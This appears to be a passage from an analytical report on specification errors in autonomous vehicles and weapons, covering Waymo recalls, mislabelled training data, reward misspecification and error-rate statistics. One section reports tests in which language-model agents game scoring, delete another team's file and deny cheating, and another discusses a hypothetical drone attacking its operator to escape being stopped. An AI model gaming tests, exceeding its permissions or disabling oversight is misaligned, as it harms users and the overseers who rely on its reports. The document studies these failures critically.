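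Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents later that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, had cited a letter listing 19 incidents and asked the company whether it would stop driving around schools at the relevant times. A year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo installed the correction.

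Some of the later incidents may have had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this as a preliminary finding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The worker's false answer was a data error, which better sensors or driving rules would not necessarily have prevented.

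A weapon could show its operator a similar question about a target. If the operator had as little evidence and time as the crew that shot down the Tornado, the weapon would be safer without the question, as long as it held fire in any uncertain case.

### The freeway incidents of 2026

In April 2026 six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the Phoenix cars had not recognised the signs. It said the San Francisco cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first cause is a failure of perception and the second is a specification error.

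New software addressed both by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority, and slowing the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo issued another update to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Wilkins quotes the federal filing's description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again covers both perception and response.

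The incident that drew the most attention occurred on 6 November, during a California Highway Patrol traffic break in San Francisco that involved no cones. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, patrol cars conduct a traffic break by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo moved onto the shoulder and tried to pass, but the police blocked it.

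A missing rule is the more likely explanation. The car steered around the patrol cars, so its sensors had presumably detected them, but it did not treat their weaving as a signal to stay back. Waymo's June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, and a traffic break on an open freeway might not meet that condition. But Waymo has not published a detailed cause, and in a system that learns from examples, a gap in the training data could produce the same behaviour as a missing rule.

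ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else. The state gave as its reason that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

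The other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The software may have treated the instruction as valid only while the officer was visible. If so, it lacked the rule that an order to stop remains in force until someone changes it. A weapon needs the same rule for an order to cease fire, because its operator may lose contact seconds after sending the order.

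Waymo's cars also tended to fail in groups, with five failing on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day near San Francisco. They run the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, others are likely to mishandle it too. Fifty drones with the same target profile could all attack pipe lorries for the same reason, and an enemy who discovered the gap could exploit it repeatedly. Waymo can recover its cars and their recordings, but a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks. Unless it transmits what its sensors detected, investigators may be unable to tell whether the attack resulted from a missing rule or a perception failure.

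## Objectives given to systems that learn

When engineers find that ordinary software lacks a rule, they can write one, but nobody wrote most of the rules in a component that learns from examples.

### What people choose and what training sets

To train a recogniser for rocket launchers, engineers collect pictures, and labellers draw a box around each vehicle and name it. The recogniser gives each possible name a probability. A formula called the loss then scores the answer, commonly as −ln(p), where p is the probability of the correct name. This gives a loss of 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. The training program calculates how a slight change in each of the recogniser's internal numbers, often tens of millions of them, would affect the loss. It then adjusts them all slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection.

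If a commander thinks that mistaking a lorry for a launcher is nine times as bad as the reverse, engineers can multiply the loss on lorry pictures by nine. That multiplier is a human-specified parameter, like the labels and the choice of pictures, but nobody specifies which part of a picture the recogniser should use. If the launchers in the training pictures have tubes and happen to stand on mud, the recogniser can reduce the loss by using either feature.

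Maven's image-recognition algorithms "rely heavily on robust data labeling", according to NGA, the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping. Breaking Defense reports that NGA awarded the company Enabled Intelligence a labelling contract worth up to $708 million over at most seven years.

The labellers' instructions in effect become part of the target profile. For *xView* (2018), a public collection of overhead images with 60 classes of object, labellers skipped anything less than about 20% visible. Training on those labels does not reward a recogniser for finding a truck almost entirely under trees. Labellers were also told to draw a separate box around each building in a tight cluster, but they sometimes drew one box around the whole group.

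### Label errors

The most common label error in several well-known image collections is a missing label. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four collections of street scenes and everyday photographs, with at least 11 people judging each object. Experts then checked samples of the images for missed objects. Depending on the collection, the original labels omitted 11.1% to 41.5% of the visible objects. Wrong names were much rarer, at 2.6% or less.

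The highest figure, for a driving dataset called KITTI, is partly due to its makers having marked some areas to be ignored. Most of the objects with missing labels were also small. Among objects at least 40 pixels high whose identity the labellers largely agreed on, the share with missing labels falls to between about 2% and 7%. Still, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found 384 label errors for pedestrians alone in 1,497 KITTI images, or about one for every four images.

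Training programs usually treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background. If the labellers overlooked a person crouching beside a truck, finding that person increases the recogniser's loss, so training pushes it to ignore similar people. A test with equally incomplete labels then counts missing them as correct. These collections are civilian, and military ones may be better or worse, but it is most important for a weapon's recogniser to find small and partly hidden people near a target.

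### Recognising the background

A recogniser can also fail when every label is correct, because it may rely on a proxy feature. This is something that appears with the target in the training pictures but has nothing to do with why it is a target, such as the mud under the launchers.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect in radar images taken from above. MSTAR, the standard public collection for more than 25 years, shows ten types of military vehicle in a single grass field. The newer ATRNet-STAR shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained and tested the same network on whole images, on images with everything but the vehicle blanked out, and on images with the vehicle itself blanked out:

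| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

When the vehicles were removed from the MSTAR images, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide frame of background, the network still identified the missing vehicle correctly almost three-quarters of the time. In the experiment with new scenes, accuracy on the training scenes was 96.8%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed a problem. On the new scenes, the network performed better when the background was completely hidden.

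SARATR-X, a larger network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more than the first network, which was trained on photographs. Its accuracy on the new scenes was only 16.8%. Telling 40 models of civilian vehicle apart is probably harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, so a weapon with fewer categories might lose less accuracy.

Shaya also tested the effect of changing the angle at which the radar looks down. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Adding training pictures of some vehicle types at the new angle reduced accuracy on the other types from 22.4% to 9.0%, and the network mostly labelled these as types that had new pictures. If an army updated its software with images of enemy launchers from a steep angle but none of pipe lorries, the software might become more likely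 to mistake the lorries for launchers.

A proxy feature is a specification error, as is the lack of pipe lorries in a training set. An easy way to find a proxy feature is to blank out the vehicle in the test images and run the test again.

### Misspecified rewards

Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to act, rather than only name what is in an image. The system tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward scores them. It gradually learns to choose the actions that score higher. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the resulting behaviour does not meet the user's expectations.

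Suppose a drone in a simulator gains one point for each launcher it hits and loses one for each other vehicle, but the commander thinks it should lose nine for each other vehicle. A cautious drone hits six launchers and nothing else, which scores six points under either weighting. A bolder one hits nine launchers and two other vehicles. Its reward is 9 − 2 = 7, but under the commander's weighting it would score 9 − 18 = −9. Training favours the bolder behaviour because it earns a reward of seven rather than six.

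*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar treatment and a computer game. Five of them made the intended outcome worse, in four cases suddenly, once the learning program passed a certain level of capability. One traffic simulation was meant to shorten journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks let cars merge onto the highway. Larger ones stopped them on the ramp so that the far more numerous cars already on the highway did not have to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the cars on the ramp were stuck.

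In most of these simulations the reward and the true outcome were positively correlated, so a designer who checked only for that correlation would have found nothing wrong. The other four faulty rewards did no measurable harm, which suggests that some mistakes in a reward are tolerable, though it is hard to know in advance which ones.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from published research on self-driving cars. Of the nine that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked.

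They then worked out how safe a car had to be for driving to score better than staying parked, a calculation with the same form as the one for a firing threshold. If arriving earns 100 points, crashing loses 50 and staying parked earns nothing, driving scores better on average whenever the chance of arriving exceeds 50 / (50 + 100), or one in three. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver and still score better by driving than by staying parked.

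These were research projects, one of them a racing game, and not cars on public roads. There is also an argument for starting with a mild penalty, since a beginner that loses too much reward for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves. But all eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward until the car drove well enough in their own tests, which is weak evidence of how it would drive elsewhere. A system also isn't penalized for damaging anything its reward leaves out, so a drone whose reward doesn't mention the power line beside a target loses nothing by destroying the line. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that reward design still received too little attention in this field.

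Engineers sometimes avoid writing a reward by having software learn one from people's approvals. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the result as

r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is what people really want, s is an irrelevant quality that also wins approval, and α is the weight on the first. Imagine a decision-support system that learns from analysts' approvals, with α at 0.5. Half its proposals are camouflaged launchers that are real 90% of the time but look unconvincing (q = 0.9, s = 0.3, r = 0.60). The other half are lorries beside a barracks that look convincing but are real targets only 40% of the time (q = 0.4, s = 0.9, r = 0.65). If the system learns to propose only the second kind, its average reward rises from 0.625 to 0.65, while the share of real targets falls from 65% to 40%. Analysts who spend 20 seconds on each target would be likely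 to produce a low α.

### The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

The best-known example of a misspecified reward in a weapon is a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it at a conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but its operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

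Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. Both he and a spokesperson denied that the Air Force had run the experiment. The War Zone noted that headquarters might not know about every obscure test at Hamilton's base. But the story's only source has withdrawn it, and Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events happened as he first described them.

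Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. For a program to learn this behaviour, the simulator would have to let the drone attack its operator and model the loss of the radio link, and the program would have to try the attack at least once. The attack would also have to increase the program's total reward. If each site is worth 10 points and the operator would refuse six of them, attacking the operator gains 60 points, so a 50-point penalty would still leave a net gain of 10.

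The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks entirely. The story also depends on the drone treating the operator's silence as permission to fire. If the drone could fire only with valid approval from the operator, it would gain nothing by killing the operator or cutting the communications link.

### How often AI agents cheat

AI agents find unintended ways to score well, although the public evidence comes from office and computing tasks. These agents are general-purpose language models that can run programs, edit files and use the internet. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

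*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios that test whether AI agents cheat. The scenarios cover 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

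| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in these rates mean little, since Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, had a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether each case should count as cheating. The company pays for the public tests itself and sells private ones to AI developers.

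Other tests produced higher rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking puzzles and checked every attempt. Models cheated in 37.1% of their apparent successes, often by looking up a published solution. Instructions not to cheat reduced the frequency of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% at best, but sometimes increased it in four models. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

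Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and told them that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

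These tests are more relevant to language-model agents that help prepare attacks than to a weapon like the Harpy, which compares radar signals with a library and has no scoring file to edit. The percentages do not estimate how often a weapon would attack the wrong target. An agent ordered to update 1,000 old target records could renew every review date without looking at new evidence. This would resemble the shortcuts in the tests and make expiry dates useless.

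*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. An Anthropic study from August gives this some support, as models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour (cited in InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). But an agent might be more careful with a target record than with a shared file, or less careful if its operators demand speed. Only tests on the actual military task could settle this.

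### Why narrow recognisers are less exposed

A recogniser that engineers freeze before launch has far fewer ways to exploit a bad objective than a general agent. It takes in an image and returns a score, so it cannot change the labels, look up the answer or cut off an operator. Because it is frozen, it also doesn't try new approaches during the mission. In training, the loss compares each answer with a label, which leaves less room for a mismatch between what people measure and what they want than rewarding a long series of actions does. Pan and colleagues found that more capable programs often exploited faulty rewards more, which also favours keeping the learned part simple.

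A simple recogniser can still take a shortcut. The radar network that identified vehicles by the grass around them reduced its loss without learning the intended task. But the shortcut doesn't change after training, which makes it easier for testers to find. An agent that can search for new shortcuts during each task is much harder to check in advance.

This advantage shrinks as designers give the learned part more to do. Sari's imagined weapon searches an area, ranks what it finds and divides up the attack. Engineers could train a program to do all of that with a single reward, or they could train only the recogniser and write the search boundary, the ranking and the cease-fire rule as ordinary code. The second design might be worse at finding launchers that keep moving, but an officer could read its rules before the weapon took off.

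## How often encoding errors occur

A well-documented accident can show how an encoding error happens, but not how often. People who ask about frequency may have any of three quantities in mind:

- the share of known failures that began in the specification
- the rate of errors per use, such as wrong classifications per thousand objects examined
- the rate of harm per use, such as wrongful deaths per thousand attacks.

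Suppose one army's drones fail on 10 of every 1,000 flights, and specification errors cause 4 of those failures. Another army's drones fail on 100 of every 1,000 flights, and specification errors cause 20 of those failures. Specification errors account for 40% of the first army's failures and only 20% of the second's, but they cause five times as many failures per flight in the second army. Neither figure measures how many people were hurt, since a drone that wrongly holds fire or bombs an empty field has also failed.

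### Shares of known failures

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 209 could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each one from the program fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. About half of the safety-related faults were functions that existed but behaved wrongly, usually because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, a requirement was missing.

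The errors that Lutz calls conditional faults closely resemble a wrongly set firing threshold, because they were nearly always a wrong value for a condition or limit. Of these faults, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all the errors in the study. This does not mean that 73% of limits were wrong, or that wrong limits caused 73% of the safety-related errors.

Engineers found all of these errors before launch, so the sample excludes any that testing missed. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, a later study by Lutz and Mikulski, covers the 189 most critical anomalies on seven spacecraft in flight. Only 25 of them (13%) involved a newly discovered or misunderstood requirement. But of the 44 anomalies that led engineers to change the flight software, 11 (25%) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. In four of those 11, the new requirement compensated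 for failed or degraded hardware, so it is hard to call the original specification mistaken.

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analyses 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the often-repeated breakdown by primary cause: 44% inadequate specification, 20% changes made after the system entered service, 15% design and implementation, 15% operation and maintenance, and 6% installation and commissioning.

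The 44% figure represents only 15 of 34 incidents. Even if HSE had drawn the incidents at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. But the booklet uses case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it probably favours failures that look avoidable in hindsight. The analysis dates from the first edition, in 1995, though HSE considers its findings still valid.

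Other people have used the figure for more than it can support. Firesmith (2006), in *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems*, presents it as evidence that poor requirements cause a large percentage of accidents. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, an article about a supplier's safety systems, adds the 15% for design and implementation and claims that when a plant first starts up, 59% of the root causes of a future dangerous fault "have already been designed in". But the 59% describes where 34 past incidents began, so it can't show how many dangerous faults, if any, a new plant has.

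Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* is the broadest recent count. It covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them in spacecraft and launch vehicles. The error was in the code or its logic in 58% of cases, in configurable data in 16%, in unexpected sensor input in 15% and in operators' commands in 11%. Engineers could have averted the problem by adding missing code in 40% of cases, and only 18% were ordinary programming mistakes.

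Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every credibly documented case they could find. This is better than choosing cases to illustrate a lesson, but it still favours expensive and famous failures. The list also doesn't include the number of flights on which the software worked.

These shares also depend on who classifies the incidents. Prokop counts the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as a data error, although the contractor's program broke a written interface specification. Prokop also calls the Patriot's clock failure at Dhahran a programming mistake, whereas Firesmith attributes it to a missing requirement for how long the system had to keep running. Both readings are reasonable, and moving one incident to another category changes Prokop's percentages by almost two points.

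Investigators often lack the evidence to do much better. Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, found that the investigators of several spacecraft accidents implicated the software in their reports but never investigated how people had developed it. *Reflections on Software Failure Analysis* (2022) reviewed research papers and found only one that reported using a root-cause method to identify the causes of software failures.

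### Recalls of cars and medical devices

Recalls provide larger numbers. NHTSA (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls in the United States in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles, but does not report how many involved software. About 4.4 million of the vehicles, or 15%, were in recalls that manufacturers remedied at least partly with over-the-air software updates. This figure is a poor substitute for a count of software faults because it leaves out software fixes installed only by dealers and may include hardware faults that new software compensates for.

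Recall Masters, a recall services company, counted 119 software campaigns affecting 8.19 million vehicles that year, according to Digital Dealer. Those campaigns would be 27% of the 447 mandated recalls in its report, or 18% of mandated recalls and voluntary notices combined if the 119 include some of the 223 voluntary notices.

A recall concerns a defect that a manufacturer has identified, and the defect may never appear in most of the recalled cars. The number of recalls also depends on how actively regulators look for defects. From 2024 to 2025, total recalls fell from 950 to 891, but the number that NHTSA classes as influenced by its own work rose from 40 to 102.

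Medical devices show how a share and a rate can point in opposite directions. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compared recalls of devices that use AI with recalls of other devices that reached the US market by the same regulatory route. The rates per device below follow from their totals:

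| | Devices without AI | Devices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 167,864 | 878 |
| Recalls | 43,100 | 162 |
| Share of recalls with a software cause | 9% | 46% |
| Recalls per 100 devices | 26 | 18 |
| Software recalls per 100 devices | 2.2 | 8.5 |

The AI devices had fewer recalls per device than the other devices, but about four times as many software recalls per device. The shares alone therefore don't show that AI makes devices much less reliable. The per-device comparison is also unfair to both groups, because most AI devices are newer and have had less time to be recalled, and many consist largely of software.

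The 46% is also uncertain because manufacturers reported most of the causes and were still investigating 23% of the AI recalls. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75% of 113 such recalls to software, but it uses a different sample and classifies the causes differently.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate that a nurse programs. Many pumps check this rate against preset limits in a "drug library", as *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains. A nurse can confirm and override a soft limit, but not a hard one. A weapon could work similarly, requiring its operator to confirm some attacks and blocking others.

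Estimates of all three quantities exist for hospital infusions because researchers can observe them at the bedside. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* attributes 17 (26%) of the 65 device-related causes of the most serious recalls to software and 45 to hardware. For errors per use, *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* reports that observers found errors in 231 (11.5%) of 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts. They judged the errors in 23 infusions (1.1% of the total) potentially harmful, and expected none to cause long-term harm or a longer hospital stay.

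Quoting the 11.5% as the risk of harm would overstate even potential harm tenfold. The figure covers every kind of error in giving an infusion, not just wrong pump programming. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* includes a 2018 study by Schnock that separates some of these errors. Wrong pump settings occurred in only 0.5% to 0.6% of infusions. Staff bypassed the check about 20 times as often, by not using the smart pump or its drug library in about 11% of infusions.

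In one neonatal unit, wrong infusion rates accounted for 21 of the 601 medication errors that staff reported (3.5%), according to *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*. In a different hospital, researchers who checked the pumps directly found a wrong rate in 8% of all infusions. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of reported errors and the second is a share of infusions. A low share of reports may only mean that staff seldom notice or report wrong rates.

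That hospital study, which *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* summarises, found 37 wrong rates and 14 wrong drugs. Its researchers estimated that smart pumps without a link to the prescription would have prevented only one of these errors. A limit catches only values outside the permitted range, and many wrong values fall inside it. Similarly, a weapon's search boundary can stop an attack outside the valley but not an attack on the wrong lorry within it.

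Hard limits can still be valuable. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports 160 attempts to exceed a hard limit over three years, some at many times the maximum dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these and found that 15 were real discrepancies, while the other five may have been staff running the pump fast to fill the tubing. Over the same period, staff overrode 8,075 of 10,168 alerts (79%) for exceeding an upper soft limit. They may have ignored good warnings, or the limits may have been too low for many legitimate doses. The number of overrides is not enough to tell which, because that depends on whether each dose was right for the baby.

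### Waymo's crash rate

Calculating a rate of harm requires a reliable count of uses. Waymo publishes the miles its robotaxis drive, which totaled 271.3 million without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023.

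Waymo made this comparison itself, but its crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and it publishes a list so that outsiders can repeat the count. It calculates the human rate from police records in the same cities, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer.

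The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, and 68% fewer crashes overall among those a person would typically report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

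The same researchers counted 50 such crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a rate for either because neither published its mileage. Without a rate, the counts don't show how safe either fleet was. The institute's calculation for Waymo relies on mileage that the company supplies voluntarily.

The 82% figure is good evidence about injuries on the roads where the cars drove, which Quartz (2026) notes were all urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. It is much weaker evidence about encoding errors, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused and leaves out mistakes that injured nobody, such as most of the illegal passes of school buses. The comparison also excludes freeways, so it misses the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. A fleet can therefore have a low injury rate while missing rules keep causing errors.

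### Error rates for the Patriot in 2003

It is difficult even to choose the denominator for a weapon's error rate. The Defense Science Board published unusually useful figures for the Patriot during the invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties near about 60 Patriot units. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and fired on two friendly aircraft. If every unit could have observed every flight, the units would have had about 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, which is consistent with the board's estimate of "in the millions".

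| Denominator | Number | Rate of firing on friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 2 in 11, or 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observations | About 2.5 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The first and last rows are both arithmetically correct, though a critic of the Patriot could quote the first and an advocate the last. A pilot planning a mission needs the rate per sortie. The first row is closer to what an officer needs when a screen shows an incoming missile, because almost one in five of the objects that Patriots fired on was friendly. But that figure depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Patriots had engaged 198 missiles and still made two mistakes, the figure would have been 1%.

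The rate per sortie probably understates the danger while crews were free to fire, because the 41,000 sorties cover all 30 days of the war and the Air Force banned firing without permission about two weeks in. If the flights were spread evenly, roughly half took place after the order, and the risk before it was about twice the overall rate. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only two shootdowns, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5,700 sorties to one in 170,000.

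All three are rates of harm, or at least of wrongful firing. Nobody has published how often Patriots misclassified a friendly aircraft and then corrected the error, or how often a crew noticed the error in time, so the rate of classification errors could be far higher than the rate of shootdowns.

### Why weapons have no public error rate

Much of the information is secret. The Defense Science Board released a summary of its Patriot findings but kept the full report classified. Armed forces have good reason for this, since an enemy who knew which objects a weapon tends to misidentify could build decoys or disguise real targets. Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment, and outsiders can seldom tell why information was withheld.

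Even with full disclosure, the samples for many weapons would be small. Nine missile engagements in a month is few compared with the millions of miles that robotaxis drive, and crews often change the software, settings or rules after a serious mistake. Combining engagements from different wars would mix different versions of the weapon and different base rates.

Decision-support systems can process far more targets, but someone still has to establish what each target really was. The disputed 10% figure for Lavender is the closest thing to a public error rate for such a system, but it covers the people the system marked, not the people killed in strikes. Investigators also cannot agree on the number of errors unless they agree on who belonged to an armed group.

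Armed forces also have no common register like the one for vehicle recalls, though journalists and volunteers have tried to fill part of this gap. *Incident 444* in the AI Incident Database covers the Tornado shootdown and links to three press and think-tank articles. It can help a researcher find the case, but it gives no count of sorties or engagements, and it wrongly names the US Air Force, rather than the Army, as the Patriot's operator.

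Counting the entries in such a database would measure publicity as much as frequency. The AI Incident Database has 27 reports on a 1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm that killed nobody, and three on the Tornado. Cases that remain secret, or that nobody recognises as errors, have no entry.

Casualty monitors start with the people killed. Through work like Airwars' list of the dead at Minab, they can establish who died, where and when, and expose deaths that an army has missed or denied. But civilian deaths can't be used to count encoding errors, because a strike on a correctly identified target may kill civilians, and a missile may hit the wrong building when it is empty. Monitors also can't normally see the target record or match score, or count the strikes that harmed no civilians.

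An armed force could calculate the missing error rates if it recorded every activation, the objects the system examined, those it attacked or recommended for attack, and what investigators later found. It would also need to check some of the objects the system rejected to learn how many real targets the system missed. Publishing totals for each type of weapon would reveal much less to an enemy than publishing the target profiles.

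Until then, the best available figures come mostly from other fields:

| Kind of error | Best available figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | 44% of the 34 incidents that HSE analysed | A share of selected failures, with no count of uses |
| Wrong limit or condition | 73% of those that Lutz examined were safety-related | Engineers found them in testing, on two spacecraft |
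| Data error | 16% of the 55 incidents that Prokop collected | Favours famous failures, and the classification is disputable |
| Implementation error | 18% of the same 55 incidents were programming mistakes | Depends on a subjective judgement of each case |
| Wrong setting entered by a user | 0.5% to 0.6% of infusions in Schnock's study | Only 11 errors, all in hospitals |
| Air defence fires on a friendly aircraft | 2 in 41,000 sorties, or 2 in 11 engagements | Two events in one war |
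| Decision-support system marks the wrong person | About 10% of a sample of people marked by Lavender | Anonymous and disputed testimony |
| Outdated target record | No public figure | The databases are secret |

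## Checking the specification and proving the software

Armed forces don't publish how often their parameters are wrong, but they can look for errors before anyone launches a weapon. The search for missing and mistaken requirements has to come before any mathematical proof of the software, because a proof can show that a program follows a written rule in every situation its designers modelled even if the rule is a bad one.

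### Looking for missing requirements

The easiest method is to give the rule to someone who didn't write it. In the rocket-launcher example, a reviewer who sees only the document can confirm that the boundary, the hours and the score don't contradict each other, while one who knows the valley can add that the pipe factory sends out its lorries before dawn. It helps to ask reviewers for something specific, such as a list of everything that satisfies the rule but shouldn't be attacked.

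Comparing the lists of two reviewers who worked separately also gives a rough estimate of how many problem cases both missed. Suppose one lists ten cases, the other lists eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If that reviewer found 40% of all the problem cases, the total is about 8 / 0.4 = 20. Together they found 14, so about six remain. This estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious cases, which is likely if they trained together.

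Hazard analysis is more systematic. McCarthy studied the Tornado shootdown with a method called STAMP, which Leveson developed. It assumes that an accident can happen even if every part works, because the parts interact badly. Often the person or program in control has a false picture of what is happening, as the Patriot crew did when they saw a missile on the screen. Analysts can take each command in a system and ask how it could become dangerous. For a loitering munition's command to dive, STAMP's categories suggest these cases:

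| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe command | The munition dives on a pipe lorry |
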